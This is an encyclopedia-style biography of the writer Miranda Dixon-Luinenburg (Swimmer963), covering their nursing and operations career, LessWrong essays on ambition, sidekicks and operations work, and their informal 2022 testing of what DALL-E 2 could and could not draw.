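# Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg (Swimmer963): career and writing on LessWrong

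## From nursing to operations and journalism

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg is a writer and former intensive-care nurse who has posted on the internet forum LessWrong since 2011 under the name Swimmer963. They have also worked in operations (the finance, logistics, hiring and planning that support an organisation's main work) and spent a year writing for the American news site Vox. Their longer LessWrong posts cover ambition and supporting roles, operations work, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the strategy of the AI company Anthropic. They have also published fiction there.

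Almost all public information about Dixon-Luinenburg's career comes from their own account. On their LessWrong profile, they write that they started posting in 2011, discovered effective altruism, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area four years later. They also mention a "past life" as an intensive-care nurse, several years in operations, and a year at Vox. Their posts and comments add job titles and some dates.

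### The communities and organisations

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI risk. The rationality community is the people and groups that formed around the forum and its aim of reasoning better. One of those groups, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran workshops on thinking and planning skills. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement, though many people belong to both. Its members try to find and carry out the most effective ways to help others. Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, both published in 2015, set out its ideas for a general audience.

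Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, its team built the version of LessWrong that launched in 2017 and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. The team adopted its present name on 1 October 2021 (LessWrong, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, 2021). Habryka (2021), in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, explained that the old name no longer fitted the work. By then the team was also making grants, running events, supporting other forums and offering Bay Area office space to organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future. On its donation page, Lightcone describes this century as critical for humanity and its own job as building the technology, infrastructure and community to get through it.

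### Nursing

Dixon-Luinenburg joined LessWrong as a nursing student. In an early discussion, during a student placement in an intensive-care unit, other forum members questioned Dixon-Luinenburg's choice of profession. The argument used a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic Type 1 thinking, which intensive care often requires, and slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking. One commenter expected Dixon-Luinenburg to learn to work faster, but doubted that they would ever match people who were naturally quick, and wondered whether another altruistic career would suit a deliberate thinker better.

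Dixon-Luinenburg conceded that a dozen careers would play more to their strengths and that academia would have been the comfortable choice, but thought the commenter had overestimated the number of naturals. The experienced nurse who supervised them made the work look effortless, yet admitted that she had been frightened for her entire first year in intensive care, even after a year on a general ward. Dixon-Luinenburg said that they were slower than most people to learn fast, automatic skills, but that they kept improving and ended up as good as everyone else.

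A second commenter appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work that requires them to give up the least. On this view, even a good nurse may have chosen badly if they would have been more productive in another job. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that they would agree if they were better at mathematics and physics. Their marks in school science had been around 90%, which they attributed to early exposure and hard work, and they saw no reason to think they were more likely than their classmates to do revolutionary research.

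That answer is reasonable, since comparative advantage depends on what the alternative would really have yielded, but it covers only one alternative and leaves out operations work, which Dixon-Luinenburg later chose. Their evidence that they would do well in nursing was also weak at that stage, since it came mostly from teachers, who had watched them work but also had reason to encourage a student.

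In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that intensive-care nurses live close to burnout. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that this sounded like a badly run unit. They thought burnout was more likely on an understaffed surgical floor, where a nurse might look after six to eight hip and knee patients at once and have seen the same kind of case for ten years. The intensive-care unit where they did their placement was probably the least understaffed part of its hospital, and they thought it had the best teamwork. Emergency medicine appealed to them much less because it had too little structure. The commenter later admitted confusing intensive care with the emergency department.

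Dixon-Luinenburg did go on to work as an intensive-care nurse. The profile does not say for how long.

### Operations

Dixon-Luinenburg moved to the Bay Area in about 2015, according to the profile. They report that their first operations work in these communities included leading logistics, unpaid, at about ten CFAR workshops. They also ran operations twice for SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students, and once for a five-day retreat on AI safety. All of this work came before 2017, though they give no dates for the individual events.

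From 2017 to 2019 they were on the operations staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA movement and runs conferences for it. They started as operations manager and later became finance lead. By their own account, they had decided to make operations their career, and they attribute some of their skill at it to intensive-care nursing. While hiring, they had many conversations about what "operations work" meant, found it surprisingly hard to explain, and began a series of LessWrong posts to work it out.

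The profile names no employer between the Centre for Effective Altruism and Vox. Neither the profile nor Dixon-Luinenburg's account of their operations background mentions a role at Lightcone Infrastructure.

### Writing about medicine

Dixon-Luinenburg continued to write about medicine on LessWrong. One post discusses *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), in which the surgeon Atul Gawande argues that short written checklists prevent errors in complicated work. By the time Dixon-Luinenburg read the book, its lessons had already spread through hospitals across North America. The post treats those lessons as hard-earned, though the central idea can easily look trivial to someone trained after the change.

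Another post discusses Julius Wagner-Jauregg, a physician who received the Nobel Prize in 1927 for infecting patients with malaria to treat psychosis caused by advanced syphilis. Syphilis at that stage was usually fatal, and the high fevers of malaria could halt it. Dixon-Luinenburg notes that the treatment often worked and that it killed around 15% of the patients. That death rate would rule out almost any treatment today, but it was more acceptable to doctors whose patients were likely to die anyway.

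Their post on humanitarian aid is closer to journalism. It describes a division among medical professionals who witness atrocities at work. Some hold to medical confidentiality and political neutrality, while others believe they should speak out. Aid workers who denounce a government or an armed group may lose access to the patients who need them, but silence may protect the people responsible. Dixon-Luinenburg wrote the post for a challenge to imitate a particular style, and warned readers at the top that it was not a typical LessWrong post.

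### Vox and after

In 2022 Dixon-Luinenburg spent a year writing for Future Perfect, a Vox section launched in 2018 to cover the world's problems from a perspective influenced by effective altruism. One of their articles, written with the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, was "Carrick Flynn may be 2022's unlikeliest congressional candidate. Here's why he's running" (14 May 2022). The EA Forum's *Carrick Flynn* cites the article.

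Flynn had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre with close ties to effective altruism, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Oregon. The article came out three days before the primary, which Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas. Dixon-Luinenburg had worked for effective altruist organisations until three years earlier. That background would have helped them explain an unusual candidate to readers unfamiliar with the movement, but it also meant that they were not reporting as an outsider.

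Their profile links to their fiction on Archive of Our Own, a site where writers post stories for free. In a comment on another author's story, they said they had worked for a long time to learn to write convincing antagonists, because they had found it hard to write characters who were not "unbearably earnest". They reported that their draft readers become more engaged when a villain succeeds, even if those readers express only hatred of the character. Dixon-Luinenburg finds villains easier to write after developing a little sympathy for them, and will invent a history for a character to help with this.

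## Ambition, supporting roles and operations work

Nursing and operations both consist largely of helping other people's plans succeed. Many members of LessWrong hoped to change the world, and Dixon-Luinenburg spent years asking whether a person who wants to do good must also want to lead, a question four of their posts address. Dixon-Luinenburg at first suspected that their own lack of ambition was a fault and worked to correct it. They later argued that ambitious people need capable supporters and that the rationality community undervalued those supporters. The last post describes the work supporters do in a small organisation.

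### Two meanings of ambition

In *How I Ended Up Non-Ambitious* (2012), Dixon-Luinenburg, then a nursing student, tried to explain why reading about rationality had changed their life so little. A popular explanation on the forum was akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided to do. They thought this did not fit them, because they were meeting all their goals, though the goals were not hard.

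Dixon-Luinenburg's dictionary gave two senses of "ambition": a strong desire to do or achieve a particular thing, usually through hard work, and a desire for success in general. They had the first kind, since they had wanted to study nursing since about the tenth grade and had worked for it. They lacked the second, and part of them did not want it. When people asked why they were not studying medicine or physics, they became defensive and argued that nursing was the morally correct choice.

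They offered four explanations but warned that they might not find the real one through introspection. The first was practicality. At about thirteen, they had concluded that people with grand hopes end up full of regret and without retirement savings, so it was better to choose an achievable plan and carry it out. Nurses seemed to do much the same daily work as doctors, without eight years of tuition fees.

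The second was fear of failure. When they were a competitive swimmer of about fourteen, more training stopped making them faster, and their coaches accused them of not trying. They decided to avoid anything that depended on being better than other people, which later became a reason against careers in physics, musical composition and writing. By 2012 they considered this a fallacy, because even school grades depend on how other students perform.

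The third explanation was a belief that ambition is immoral and that good people live simple, selfless lives. Dixon-Luinenburg distrusted it because it let them feel superior to people they partly envied. The last explanation was a kind of laziness that other people mistook for diligence. Working twelve-hour shifts made Dixon-Luinenburg feel productive and left them too tired for the harder work of deciding what to do next.

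Dixon-Luinenburg chose nursing partly because they thought they were bad at empathy, coordination and emergencies and wanted to be forced to improve. Hospital placements made them far more anxious than any exam had. Fear of failure is a poor explanation for the choice, because someone who mainly wanted to avoid failing would have stayed with academic work, which Dixon-Luinenburg found easy. The fear seems to have kept them out of open competition more than out of difficult work.

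One commenter, who was training to be a psychiatrist, thought that ambition without a particular aim puts "the cart before the horse", and that people who decide to be ambitious before finding something to be ambitious about rarely do well. For a kidney infection, the commenter would want a doctor who had always dreamed of treating kidneys, and would avoid one who had picked medicine for its prestige. On this view, Dixon-Luinenburg already had the kind of ambition worth having.

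The commenter made an exception for helping others, where ambition might be a moral duty even if it meant taking a lucrative job to give the money away. That exception matters a great deal on LessWrong. A person who wants to do as much good as possible has an aim, but it is so general that they still have to find a task, much like someone who only wants to be successful.

### Learning to be more ambitious

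Dixon-Luinenburg published a follow-up in July 2013, a year and a half and two CFAR workshops later. They no longer felt much kinship with the person who had written the earlier post. They estimated that a quarter to half of the change was deliberate and the rest was drift, and that at least half of their explanation for it was probably wrong.

They revised three of the four explanations. They still thought of themselves as practical, but no longer considered practicality better than idealism, because someone has to imagine a better state of affairs before anyone can work towards it. They also reluctantly admitted that nursing might not be the way they could help the most people.

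Dixon-Luinenburg still feared failure but had come to think the fear exaggerated the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, told them that they seldom failed at anything, and they took this as a sign that they were attempting things that were too easy. They had made embarrassing mistakes during a hospital placement that spring but passed it and got a job in intensive care. They were also learning to look for causes of mistakes outside themselves, such as medication records that staff copy by hand, which will produce errors no matter who copies them.

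Dixon-Luinenburg's belief that ambition is immoral changed most. Yudkowsky asked them to list ten areas in which they were above average, which they found painful. They concluded that refusing to admit a strength is not a virtue, because a person who cannot say what they are good at cannot tell which problems they could solve. Only their belief about laziness did not change. Procrastination had, if anything, become more of a problem now that they were attempting harder things.

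Dixon-Luinenburg gave CFAR most of the credit for making them more comfortable with ambition, but gave little of it to the classes. The main influence was the people at the workshops, who talked openly about their strengths and weaknesses without being shunned for it, so ambition began to feel normal. Dixon-Luinenburg was also helped by "goal factoring", a technique for working out which goals an action serves. It showed them that feeling guilty about ambitious thoughts achieved nothing they wanted.

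Being around people who share an idea can make it feel normal, whether or not it is right. Dixon-Luinenburg conceded that they might have believed Yudkowsky partly because of his standing, but said they had already decided they wanted to change. Eighteen months later, they described a less welcome influence of the same community. People who didn't want to be heroes could easily conclude that something was wrong with themselves, because those around them admired heroes.

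### The case for sidekicks

*The Importance of Sidekicks* (January 2015) began with a CFAR session the previous summer. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, talked about having an "aura of destiny", which meant roughly seeing yourself as the person you will be in 25 years, after you have saved the world. Dixon-Luinenburg could not see themselves that way. A friend suggested Samwise from *The Lord of the Rings*, whose loyalty and competence allow the hero, Frodo, to finish his quest. Dixon-Luinenburg recognised themselves in Samwise at once. They use "sidekick" for anyone who would rather support another person's project than lead one.

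Their argument has four premises:

1. People differ in their basic drives, and some want to support a leader without wanting to become one. Insecurity is not the reason.
2. Leaders can manage without such people but achieve much more with them.
3. Talented supporters are in short supply, perhaps even more so than leaders.
4. A community that praises only heroes makes these people feel inadequate and drives some of them away.

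A person can do a lot of good without wanting to lead, and the rationality community should welcome people who prefer to help. Dixon-Luinenburg had considered leaving the community because they preferred helping to leading.

The evidence for the first premise is testimony. Several friends recognised themselves in the description. The friend who had suggested Samwise would have felt insulted by repeated comparisons to sidekicks, but observed that a Samwise with no self-doubt would still be Samwise. A commenter who described himself as competitive, driven and well paid wrote that he would always choose to be chief of staff over president, and that he had led when necessary and was good at it but did not love it. His case counts against the idea that every sidekick is a hero who lacks confidence. Only people moved by the post came forward, so their replies don't show how common the preference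 is.

Some commenters suspected that expectations about gender explained this preference. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that most of the people who had thanked them privately were men, and that the origin of a preference does not determine which job will suit a person. But Dixon-Luinenburg worried that, outside LessWrong, the same message might discourage women from becoming chief executives.

The second premise is plausible, and readers supplied examples from outside the community. Charlie Munger spent decades as Warren Buffett's deputy at the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and Scottie Pippen became one of basketball's greats playing alongside Michael Jordan. The shortage of supporters is harder to establish. Dixon-Luinenburg gave no figures and knew of only one leader who was deliberately looking for a sidekick, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The best support came from a commenter who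 worked on open-source software and said that many projects there die because everyone wants to lead their own version. The commenter added that it is hard to be even a moderately good helper, since unskilled helpers create extra work for the people in charge.

Another commenter asked whether being a sidekick was supposed to be the best way for some people to have an impact, or only an admirable one. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that their main point was more modest. People had been offered two options, being a hero or being insignificant, and being a sidekick was a third. Many sidekicks would choose insignificance over being a hero, so the good they might have done as heroes was beside the point. The commenter suggested comparing the roles by expected impact, the good a person would do in each weighted by the chance of success. If sidekicks are scarce, a good one may well achieve more than a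 mediocre hero. Dixon-Luinenburg agreed. The claim that sidekicks often do more good therefore depends on the shortage, but the claim about motivation does not.

Yudkowsky endorsed the post and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus on heroes. Another reader thought the focus came from isolation, since many members had grown up with nobody around them who shared their concerns and so had no leader to follow. If only one hobbit in the Shire cared about destroying the ring, the reader argued, it had better be Frodo, because Samwise would settle for a lesser mission that already had a leader. But the reader thought that once such people find one another, a community of only would-be leaders is wasteful.

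### The risk of exploitation

The most serious objection came from a commenter who thought that people who call themselves sidekicks invite exploitation by people who call themselves heroes, and that a healthy community would discourage both labels. Frodo is fictional, and someone who looks for a real hero to serve may well find a fool or a charlatan.

A second commenter distinguished working as an assistant, which ends when you leave the office, from being someone's assistant, which never ends. They advised programmers to think of their work as something they exchange for money, and argued that workers who feel devoted to a job drive down pay and conditions for everyone else who does it.

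Dixon-Luinenburg answered that they craved being useful and did not think this was unhealthy. It did tempt them to give too much, but so did nursing, where a person who accepts every overtime shift can end up working 70 hours a week. In their limited experience, leaders were more often afraid of pushing a sidekick too hard. They granted that when "being" an assistant goes wrong, the result may be worse than when a job does. They also agreed that a community might do best to drop the labels "hero" and "sidekick", but thought that a community that insists on having heroes needs sidekicks too.

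The reply about leaders' intentions is the weakest part of this, because it rests on little experience and a considerate leader can still exhaust someone who never refuses a request. Dixon-Luinenburg's plan to retrain as an executive assistant and keep their nursing licence valid was more reassuring, because it meant they would always have other work to go to. Another commenter suggested that the sidekick write down at the start what they want from the arrangement, and stay only while the leader treats them well and the work serves goals they share.

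### When the leader is wrong

In their original statement, Dixon-Luinenburg promised to stand by a leader "whatever it takes" once that leader had earned their loyalty. Their friends soon qualified this for cases where the leader is failing or wrong. Sarah Constantin, a writer in the community, pointed out that Samwise stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going when Frodo is failing. Another friend said they would take over from a leader who proved to be fundamentally wrong, though it would feel like a personal tragedy.

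Dixon-Luinenburg answered similarly when a commenter asked what they would do if their Frodo became too ill to continue. They said they would make sure he was comfortable and then, with difficulty, find another. Their first loyalty was to the project. A sidekick of this kind gives up most of the initiative but still has to judge whether the leader is right, both when choosing one and throughout the work.

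A case from Dixon-Luinenburg's nursing work shows how hard that judgement can be. A patient with heart failure was struggling to breathe. A ventilator would probably have meant six months in hospital, so the doctor put it off as long as possible. Dixon-Luinenburg spent twelve hours a day with the patient, while the doctor spent about five minutes. To the doctor, it made little difference whether the ventilator was started on Monday or Thursday, but to Dixon-Luinenburg, waiting meant extra days of pain and confusion for the patient. The patient suffered for five days and then went on the ventilator anyway.

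Even afterwards, it was not clear that the doctor had been wrong. Dixon-Luinenburg thought the disagreement was mostly about values, and they had looked for a better plan and not found one. But the hospital gave them ways to object. They could suggest a treatment or refuse to carry out an unsafe one, and a pharmacist would question a doubtful prescription. Someone who works for a single leader has no equivalent of the pharmacist, so they have to do more of the objecting themselves.

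Dixon-Luinenburg described this patient in a discussion of "heroic responsibility", an idea from Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Someone who accepts it treats every outcome as their own fault and never accepts having followed the rules or told someone in charge as an excuse. Dixon-Luinenburg had adopted the idea and expected to leave nursing because of it. They decided not to recommend it to colleagues, who they thought would feel insulted or burn out.

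A later reader said the sidekicks post had helped them and recommended it to anyone made uneasy by writings on heroic responsibility. The post can relieve such readers only of the duty to lead. A sidekick who sees the leader going wrong and keeps quiet has still failed by the standard of heroic responsibility and by Constantin's.

On the EA Forum, commenters on *I am Samwise*, a post linking to the same essay, defined heroes differently. One defined a hero as someone who takes personal responsibility for solving the world's problems, which would include a sidekick who had chosen their leader with care. Another thought of heroes as people who start new ventures, and placed "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate, closer to the sidekick's role. By the first definition, a person who wants to do good probably should want to be a hero, but need not want to be in charge.

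### What operations staff do

After leaving the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, Dixon-Luinenburg began their series on operations. Unlike a sidekick, who supports a person, operations staff usually support a whole organisation. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the EA movement, had described operations staff as allowing everyone else to concentrate on their core tasks and get as much done as possible, and Dixon-Luinenburg started from that description.

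Dixon-Luinenburg doubted that these jobs form a single natural category, since no set of features is common to all of them, but found "operations" a useful shorthand. Some of the work keeps an organisation running, such as paying bills, keeping accounts and complying with tax and employment law. Operations staff also carry out projects and save their colleagues time, for instance by making expenses easy to claim. Personal and executive assistants save time for one person by taking over their email, travel and scheduling.

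The word "operations" can mislead outsiders, because in large companies it often means manufacturing or the supply chain, while finance and hiring staff are called by the names of those jobs. Some people in the EA movement would therefore prefer to call the support work "administration". Dixon-Luinenburg thought the broader label "operations" made most sense in small organisations, where none of these tasks fills a full-time job.

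Their central example is a generalist in an organisation of 10 to 20 people. This person is the main administrator and may handle everything from payroll and legal compliance to office software and fundraising. They know more about the details than anyone else, so they mostly set their own deadlines and priorities. If the organisation is growing, they must also design new systems. The job therefore requires a lot of initiative from someone who may not want to lead.

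Dixon-Luinenburg left out internal technical support and computer system maintenance, which also help other staff to work but require specific technical skills. The distinction is not sharp, since accounting takes training too, and Dixon-Luinenburg admitted to knowing little about the technical jobs.

They thought that being "good at ops" comes mostly from a style of attention. A researcher needs to concentrate on one complicated problem for a long time, while operations staff have to keep track of many small tasks, most of them easy on their own, and reorder them whenever something urgent arrives. Operations staff spend most of their time on details, and care more about how a bank behaves in practice than how it ought to behave. They still need to check often enough which tasks serve the organisation's goals.

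Operations staff can never finish everything, so they have to decide what to do imperfectly. Better accounting software may save time for years, but switching to it is seldom worth missing a deadline. Lawyers and auditors tend to recommend the safest possible procedure without estimating how large the risk is, so operations staff must judge whether the extra safety is worth it. Good operations staff notice when a figure in the accounts looks wrong, even while distracted, and anticipate how a plan could fail.

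Most people learn operations work on the job, and some tasks will go wrong. Dixon-Luinenburg thought that an organisation can recover from almost any of these mistakes, but that the person responsible needs to be able to take criticism. Colleagues rarely notice the work when it goes well, so most of their feedback is negative.

One commenter found that working in operations also affects how intelligent people think you are. They had done research in graduate school and then worked as a nanny before moving into operations, and people treated them differently in each role. Operations gave them few chances to look clever, and the tasks varied so much that they were always a beginner at something. The commenter thought people associate conscientiousness and agreeableness, which the job rewards, with lower intelligence. They had learned to take pride in being responsible and hard-working, and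 warned LessWrong readers who care about seeming clever to think twice about operations work.

Dixon-Luinenburg agreed that this was "kind of true in practice". They had never felt it at the Centre for Effective Altruism, but they cared less than most about seeming intelligent and might not have noticed. They thought people underestimated the work, since finance and accounting in particular demand a lot of general intelligence. These are only two people's experiences, but if they are typical, some people who would be good at supporting others may try to lead because support work earns less respect. Dixon-Luinenburg had met the same attitude in 2012, when people kept asking them why they wanted to be a nurse.

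Dixon-Luinenburg planned to return to the subject in a later post about who is suited to operations, with others covering the various job titles and skills such as delegation and handling interruptions. When LessWrong members later reviewed the introductory post, one regretted that Dixon-Luinenburg had never completed the series. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that they had not known how much readers were getting out of it and still had their notes for the rest.

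## What DALL-E 2 could and could not draw

In 2022, Dixon-Luinenburg got access to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new system for making images from written descriptions, or prompts. Access was then by invitation. They spent a few days, probably dozens of hours in all, finding out what it did well and badly. They published the results on 1 May as *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, then ran many more prompts that readers requested in the comments.

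The experiment was informal. DALL-E 2 returned ten images for each prompt, and Dixon-Luinenburg chose which to show, reworded prompts that failed and did not count successes and failures. OpenAI's rules also barred them from sharing photorealistic faces, so some of the output was never shown. One good image shows that the system could draw a subject, and half an hour of failed rewording is decent evidence that it could not, but hand-picked examples don't show how often it succeeded.

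For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote fourteen captions that they expected to be hard, ran them at the default settings and judged all ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. They cited Dixon-Luinenburg's post as similar work by a user who was willing to try many wordings and had met the same problems. The agreement is useful because a fixed caption can fail through unlucky wording, while a user who tries many wordings can succeed through a lucky image.

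### Strengths and failures

DALL-E 2 did best on subjects common in stock photos, such as close-ups of animals, restaurant food, jewellery and wedding dresses. It could draw well-known film characters in almost any art style, and loose styles such as pencil sketch or impressionist watercolour hid the fine details it got wrong. It was also good with familiar objects. When given only a list of eight (a box, a chair, a computer, a ceiling fan, a lamp, a rug, a window and a desk), it consistently drew at least seven. It arranged them sensibly and added walls and a floor.

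Dixon-Luinenburg had hoped to use DALL-E 2 to illustrate fiction, including their own, but was disappointed. It could draw one character with a list of specific traits, but it mixed up the traits of two characters. Even Captain America and Iron Man, whom it drew well separately, came out blended. Someone on Twitter had failed to get a picture of two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers, on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass. Dixon-Luinenburg tried for half an hour and could get either New York with a pirate ship or dogs in uniform with spyglasses, but not both.

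Unusual objects were another weakness. No wording produced an Otto bicycle, a Victorian machine with its two wheels side by side. Requests for a dress made of Kermit the Frog toys kept producing a Kermit toy in a dress. Dixon-Luinenburg thought the system was defaulting to whatever was most common in its training images.

Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that DALL-E 2 also "really really cannot spell", except for the word STOP on a stop sign. A reader asked whether single characters would be easier. The prompt "Number 8" worked, mostly producing house numbers, but "The letters X Y and Z" gave muddled results. DALL-E 2 also had trouble with counting. It could not draw a row of five squares, and when Dixon-Luinenburg asked for a die with a one on top, one image in ten was right and another die had nine spots. It also drew cats when asked for an animal with no resemblance to a cat.

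Users could also select part of an image and describe how it should change. This sometimes worked well, as when DALL-E 2 added a missing top to a dress, but often nothing changed. When Dixon-Luinenburg selected a computer and asked DALL-E 2 to make it levitate, they got a levitating fan and a levitating box.

### Attribute binding

Several of these failures involve attribute binding, which means giving each described trait to the right person or object. Drawing a tall woman with red hair beside a short man with black hair requires a lot of binding, while drawing a list of eight objects requires none, because each object only has to appear somewhere.

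Dixon-Luinenburg guessed that when a prompt described two characters, DALL-E 2 treated their traits as a separate list and assigned them between the characters mostly at random. Traits also appeared on clothes and scenery. A request for a girl with pink hair often produced pink walls or pink clothes, and several images of Rapunzel showed her in a gown apparently made of hair.

There was an exception. Two characters who differed in exactly one trait, such as hair colour, usually came out right. Dixon-Luinenburg pointed out that random dealing would also produce this result, and a short calculation, added here and not taken from the post, shows why. Suppose two characters differ in *k* traits, and the model tosses a coin for each trait to decide which character gets which version. The tosses can fall in 2^*k* ways. Two of those ways are correct, because it does not matter which character stands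 on the left. The chance of a correct picture is therefore

2 / 2^*k* = 1 / 2^(*k*−1).

With one trait the chance is 1, so success is no evidence that the model can bind. The chance falls to 1/2 with two traits and 1/4 with three.

If DALL-E 2 dealt traits to the characters at random, choosing the best of ten images would further improve the odds of getting a correct one. With three traits, the chance that at least one image in ten is correct is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. Dixon-Luinenburg's own scene involved four traits (age, gender, hair colour and position), which would still give about a 74% chance per batch. The repeated failures suggest that DALL-E 2 did something worse than random dealing, such as giving both characters the same trait or a mixture, as it did with the two superheroes.

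One reader predicted that DALL-E 2 would more easily give characters the right traits when those traits usually go together. This fits what another reader noticed about a later prompt, "Good versus evil in a climactic battle", where the good side looked like knights and the evil side like demons. The model could have produced those pairings from associations in its training data, without relying on the prompt to determine which side had which traits. A fair test of whether it can match traits to characters needs traits that are equally likely to belong to either character.

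### How DALL-E 2 turned text into an image

OpenAI had described the design a few weeks earlier. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built it around CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI had trained CLIP to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings. DALL-E 2 then worked in four steps:

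1. CLIP converted the caption into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior used the caption and its embedding to generate an image embedding, a guess at the numbers CLIP would give to a matching picture. It made two guesses and kept the one closer to the text embedding.
3. A network called the decoder turned the image embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. It started from random noise and removed the noise a little at a time, a method called diffusion.
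4. Two more diffusion networks enlarged the picture, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side, without using the caption.

If *y* is the caption, *z* the image embedding and *x* the picture, the whole process is

P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) × P(*z* | *y*).

The decoder supplies the second-to-last term and the prior supplies the last. The public version had networks of similar size, but OpenAI had changed the design somewhat, trained the model for longer, and filtered the training images for quality and safety.

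DALL-E 2's weak point was its image embedding, which held 1,024 numbers however long the caption was. Ramesh and colleagues found that they could compress it to 319 numbers with almost no loss. They reported that DALL-E 2 was worse at matching attributes to objects, as in "a red cube on top of a blue cube", than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that worked from the caption without a CLIP embedding. When they converted real pictures into embeddings and back again, the objects often came back with their colours swapped. A misread caption cannot explain this result, because the experiment started from a picture. The embedding apparently recorded which objects and colours were present, but not reliably which belonged together.

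The decoder received the caption as well as the embedding. OpenAI's researchers had kept the caption input partly because they hoped it would help with binding, but it helped little.

They had similar explanations for the other faults. The embedding might not record the spelling of words in a picture, and the system split captions into chunks of several letters, which hid their spelling. Crowded scenes lacked detail, perhaps because each picture started at only 64 by 64 pixels. In return, human judges found DALL-E 2's images more diverse than GLIDE's about 70% of the time, though they thought its images matched the caption better only 45% of the time.

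### Branwen's reply and Google's Imagen

A reader asked how many of the failures more computing power and training data would fix. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, answered at length in the comments and later republished the answer as *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. Branwen thought known techniques could fix all the failures, and attributed them to OpenAI's choices, the CLIP-based design and a lack of scale.

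Branwen attributed DALL-E 2's poor faces and poor anime to OpenAI's choices. Dixon-Luinenburg had also suspected that OpenAI had deliberately limited faces to prevent faked pictures of celebrities, but guessed that the anime was poor because the training data contained a lot of bad anime. Branwen replied that a model trained on bad anime would draw bad anime, whereas DALL-E 2 produced video-game graphics and people in costume, as if OpenAI had left anime out of the training data altogether. Branwen's explanation fits those images better.

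DALL-E 2's poor spelling was harder to explain. The first DALL-E could put words on teapots and shopfronts, though imperfectly, and much smaller models did it well, so the problem had to be specific to DALL-E 2. Branwen suspected the embedding, the splitting of captions into chunks, or a shortage of training images with text in them, and proposed testing GLIDE on its own. It should spell much better than DALL-E 2 if the embedding was at fault, and about as badly if the training data was.

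Branwen blamed the CLIP embedding outright for DALL-E 2's trouble with complex scenes. An embedding of fixed size can hold only so many details. CLIP also learned by matching pictures to captions, and it was rarely given two pictures of the same objects in different arrangements. So it could do well in training without learning how "the red box is on top of the blue box" differs from the reverse. CLIP's text network was also tiny, with about 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in the basic version. Branwen recommended replacing it with a proper language model.

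Branwen acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin, since OpenAI had shown only one comparison with GLIDE, on one pair of cubes. Another reader doubted the diagnosis after seeing DALL-E 2's attempts at the three wise monkeys. The monkeys all had their hands on their heads in some way, but the system did not seem to capture that each should cover something different. The reader suggested that the part that drew the picture might also be at fault.

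Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022, provided a better test within weeks. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. Like DALL-E 2, Imagen drew a 64-by-64 picture and enlarged it twice, but it had no CLIP embedding and no prior. It encoded captions with T5-XXL, a language model of 4.6 billion parameters that Google had trained on text alone. Saharia and colleagues wrote 200 prompts to test colours, counting, positions, written words and other difficulties, and showed people eight images from each system. The judges preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both image quality and how well the images matched the prompts.

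Imagen and DALL-E 2 differed in many ways, so the result alone does not show which ones mattered. Comparisons between versions of Imagen are more informative. Judges preferred the version with T5-XXL to one with CLIP's text network in all 11 prompt categories. Enlarging the language model helped more than enlarging the network that drew the picture. Letting the drawing network use the whole sequence of words also worked much better than compressing the caption into a single summary, which is close to what Branwen had said about fixed-size embeddings.

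Branwen took Imagen as strong evidence that scaling up the existing components would be enough. It is better evidence for the diagnosis of CLIP than for that prediction, because Google had removed a central part of the design as well as enlarging the language model. The judges also said only which system they preferred, so their answers don't show how often Imagen got binding right. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, so nobody outside the company could spend dozens of hours looking for its weaknesses.

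### Studying a model through its behaviour

LessWrong's staff "curated" Dixon-Luinenburg's post, meaning that they chose to feature it. Their previous choice had been *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Some researchers examine the internal workings of AI models, much as neuroscientists study brains, but Shlegeris wanted more people to work like psychologists and learn about models from their behaviour alone. The curator who wrote the notice called Dixon-Luinenburg's post a great demonstration of this approach. The curator was not yet convinced that the approach would be especially fruitful, but thought such posts gave a better idea of what a model could do than the samples companies publish at launch.

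The approach worked well for attribute binding. Dixon-Luinenburg inferred from the pictures that DALL-E 2 stored traits together, separately from the characters they belonged to, and OpenAI's researchers had reached much the same view from experiments on the embedding. The two findings were not fully independent, since Dixon-Luinenburg knew something about the new design and mentioned it when discussing spelling. The approach worked less well for causes outside the model, because nobody could tell from the pictures alone whether a fault came from the training data, the design or a company rule.

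### What still goes wrong in 2026

Image generators have improved most at spelling. In 2026 Branwen added a note that several systems, including Google's Nano Banana Pro, could produce large amounts of accurate text, and that people had largely forgotten spelling was ever a problem.

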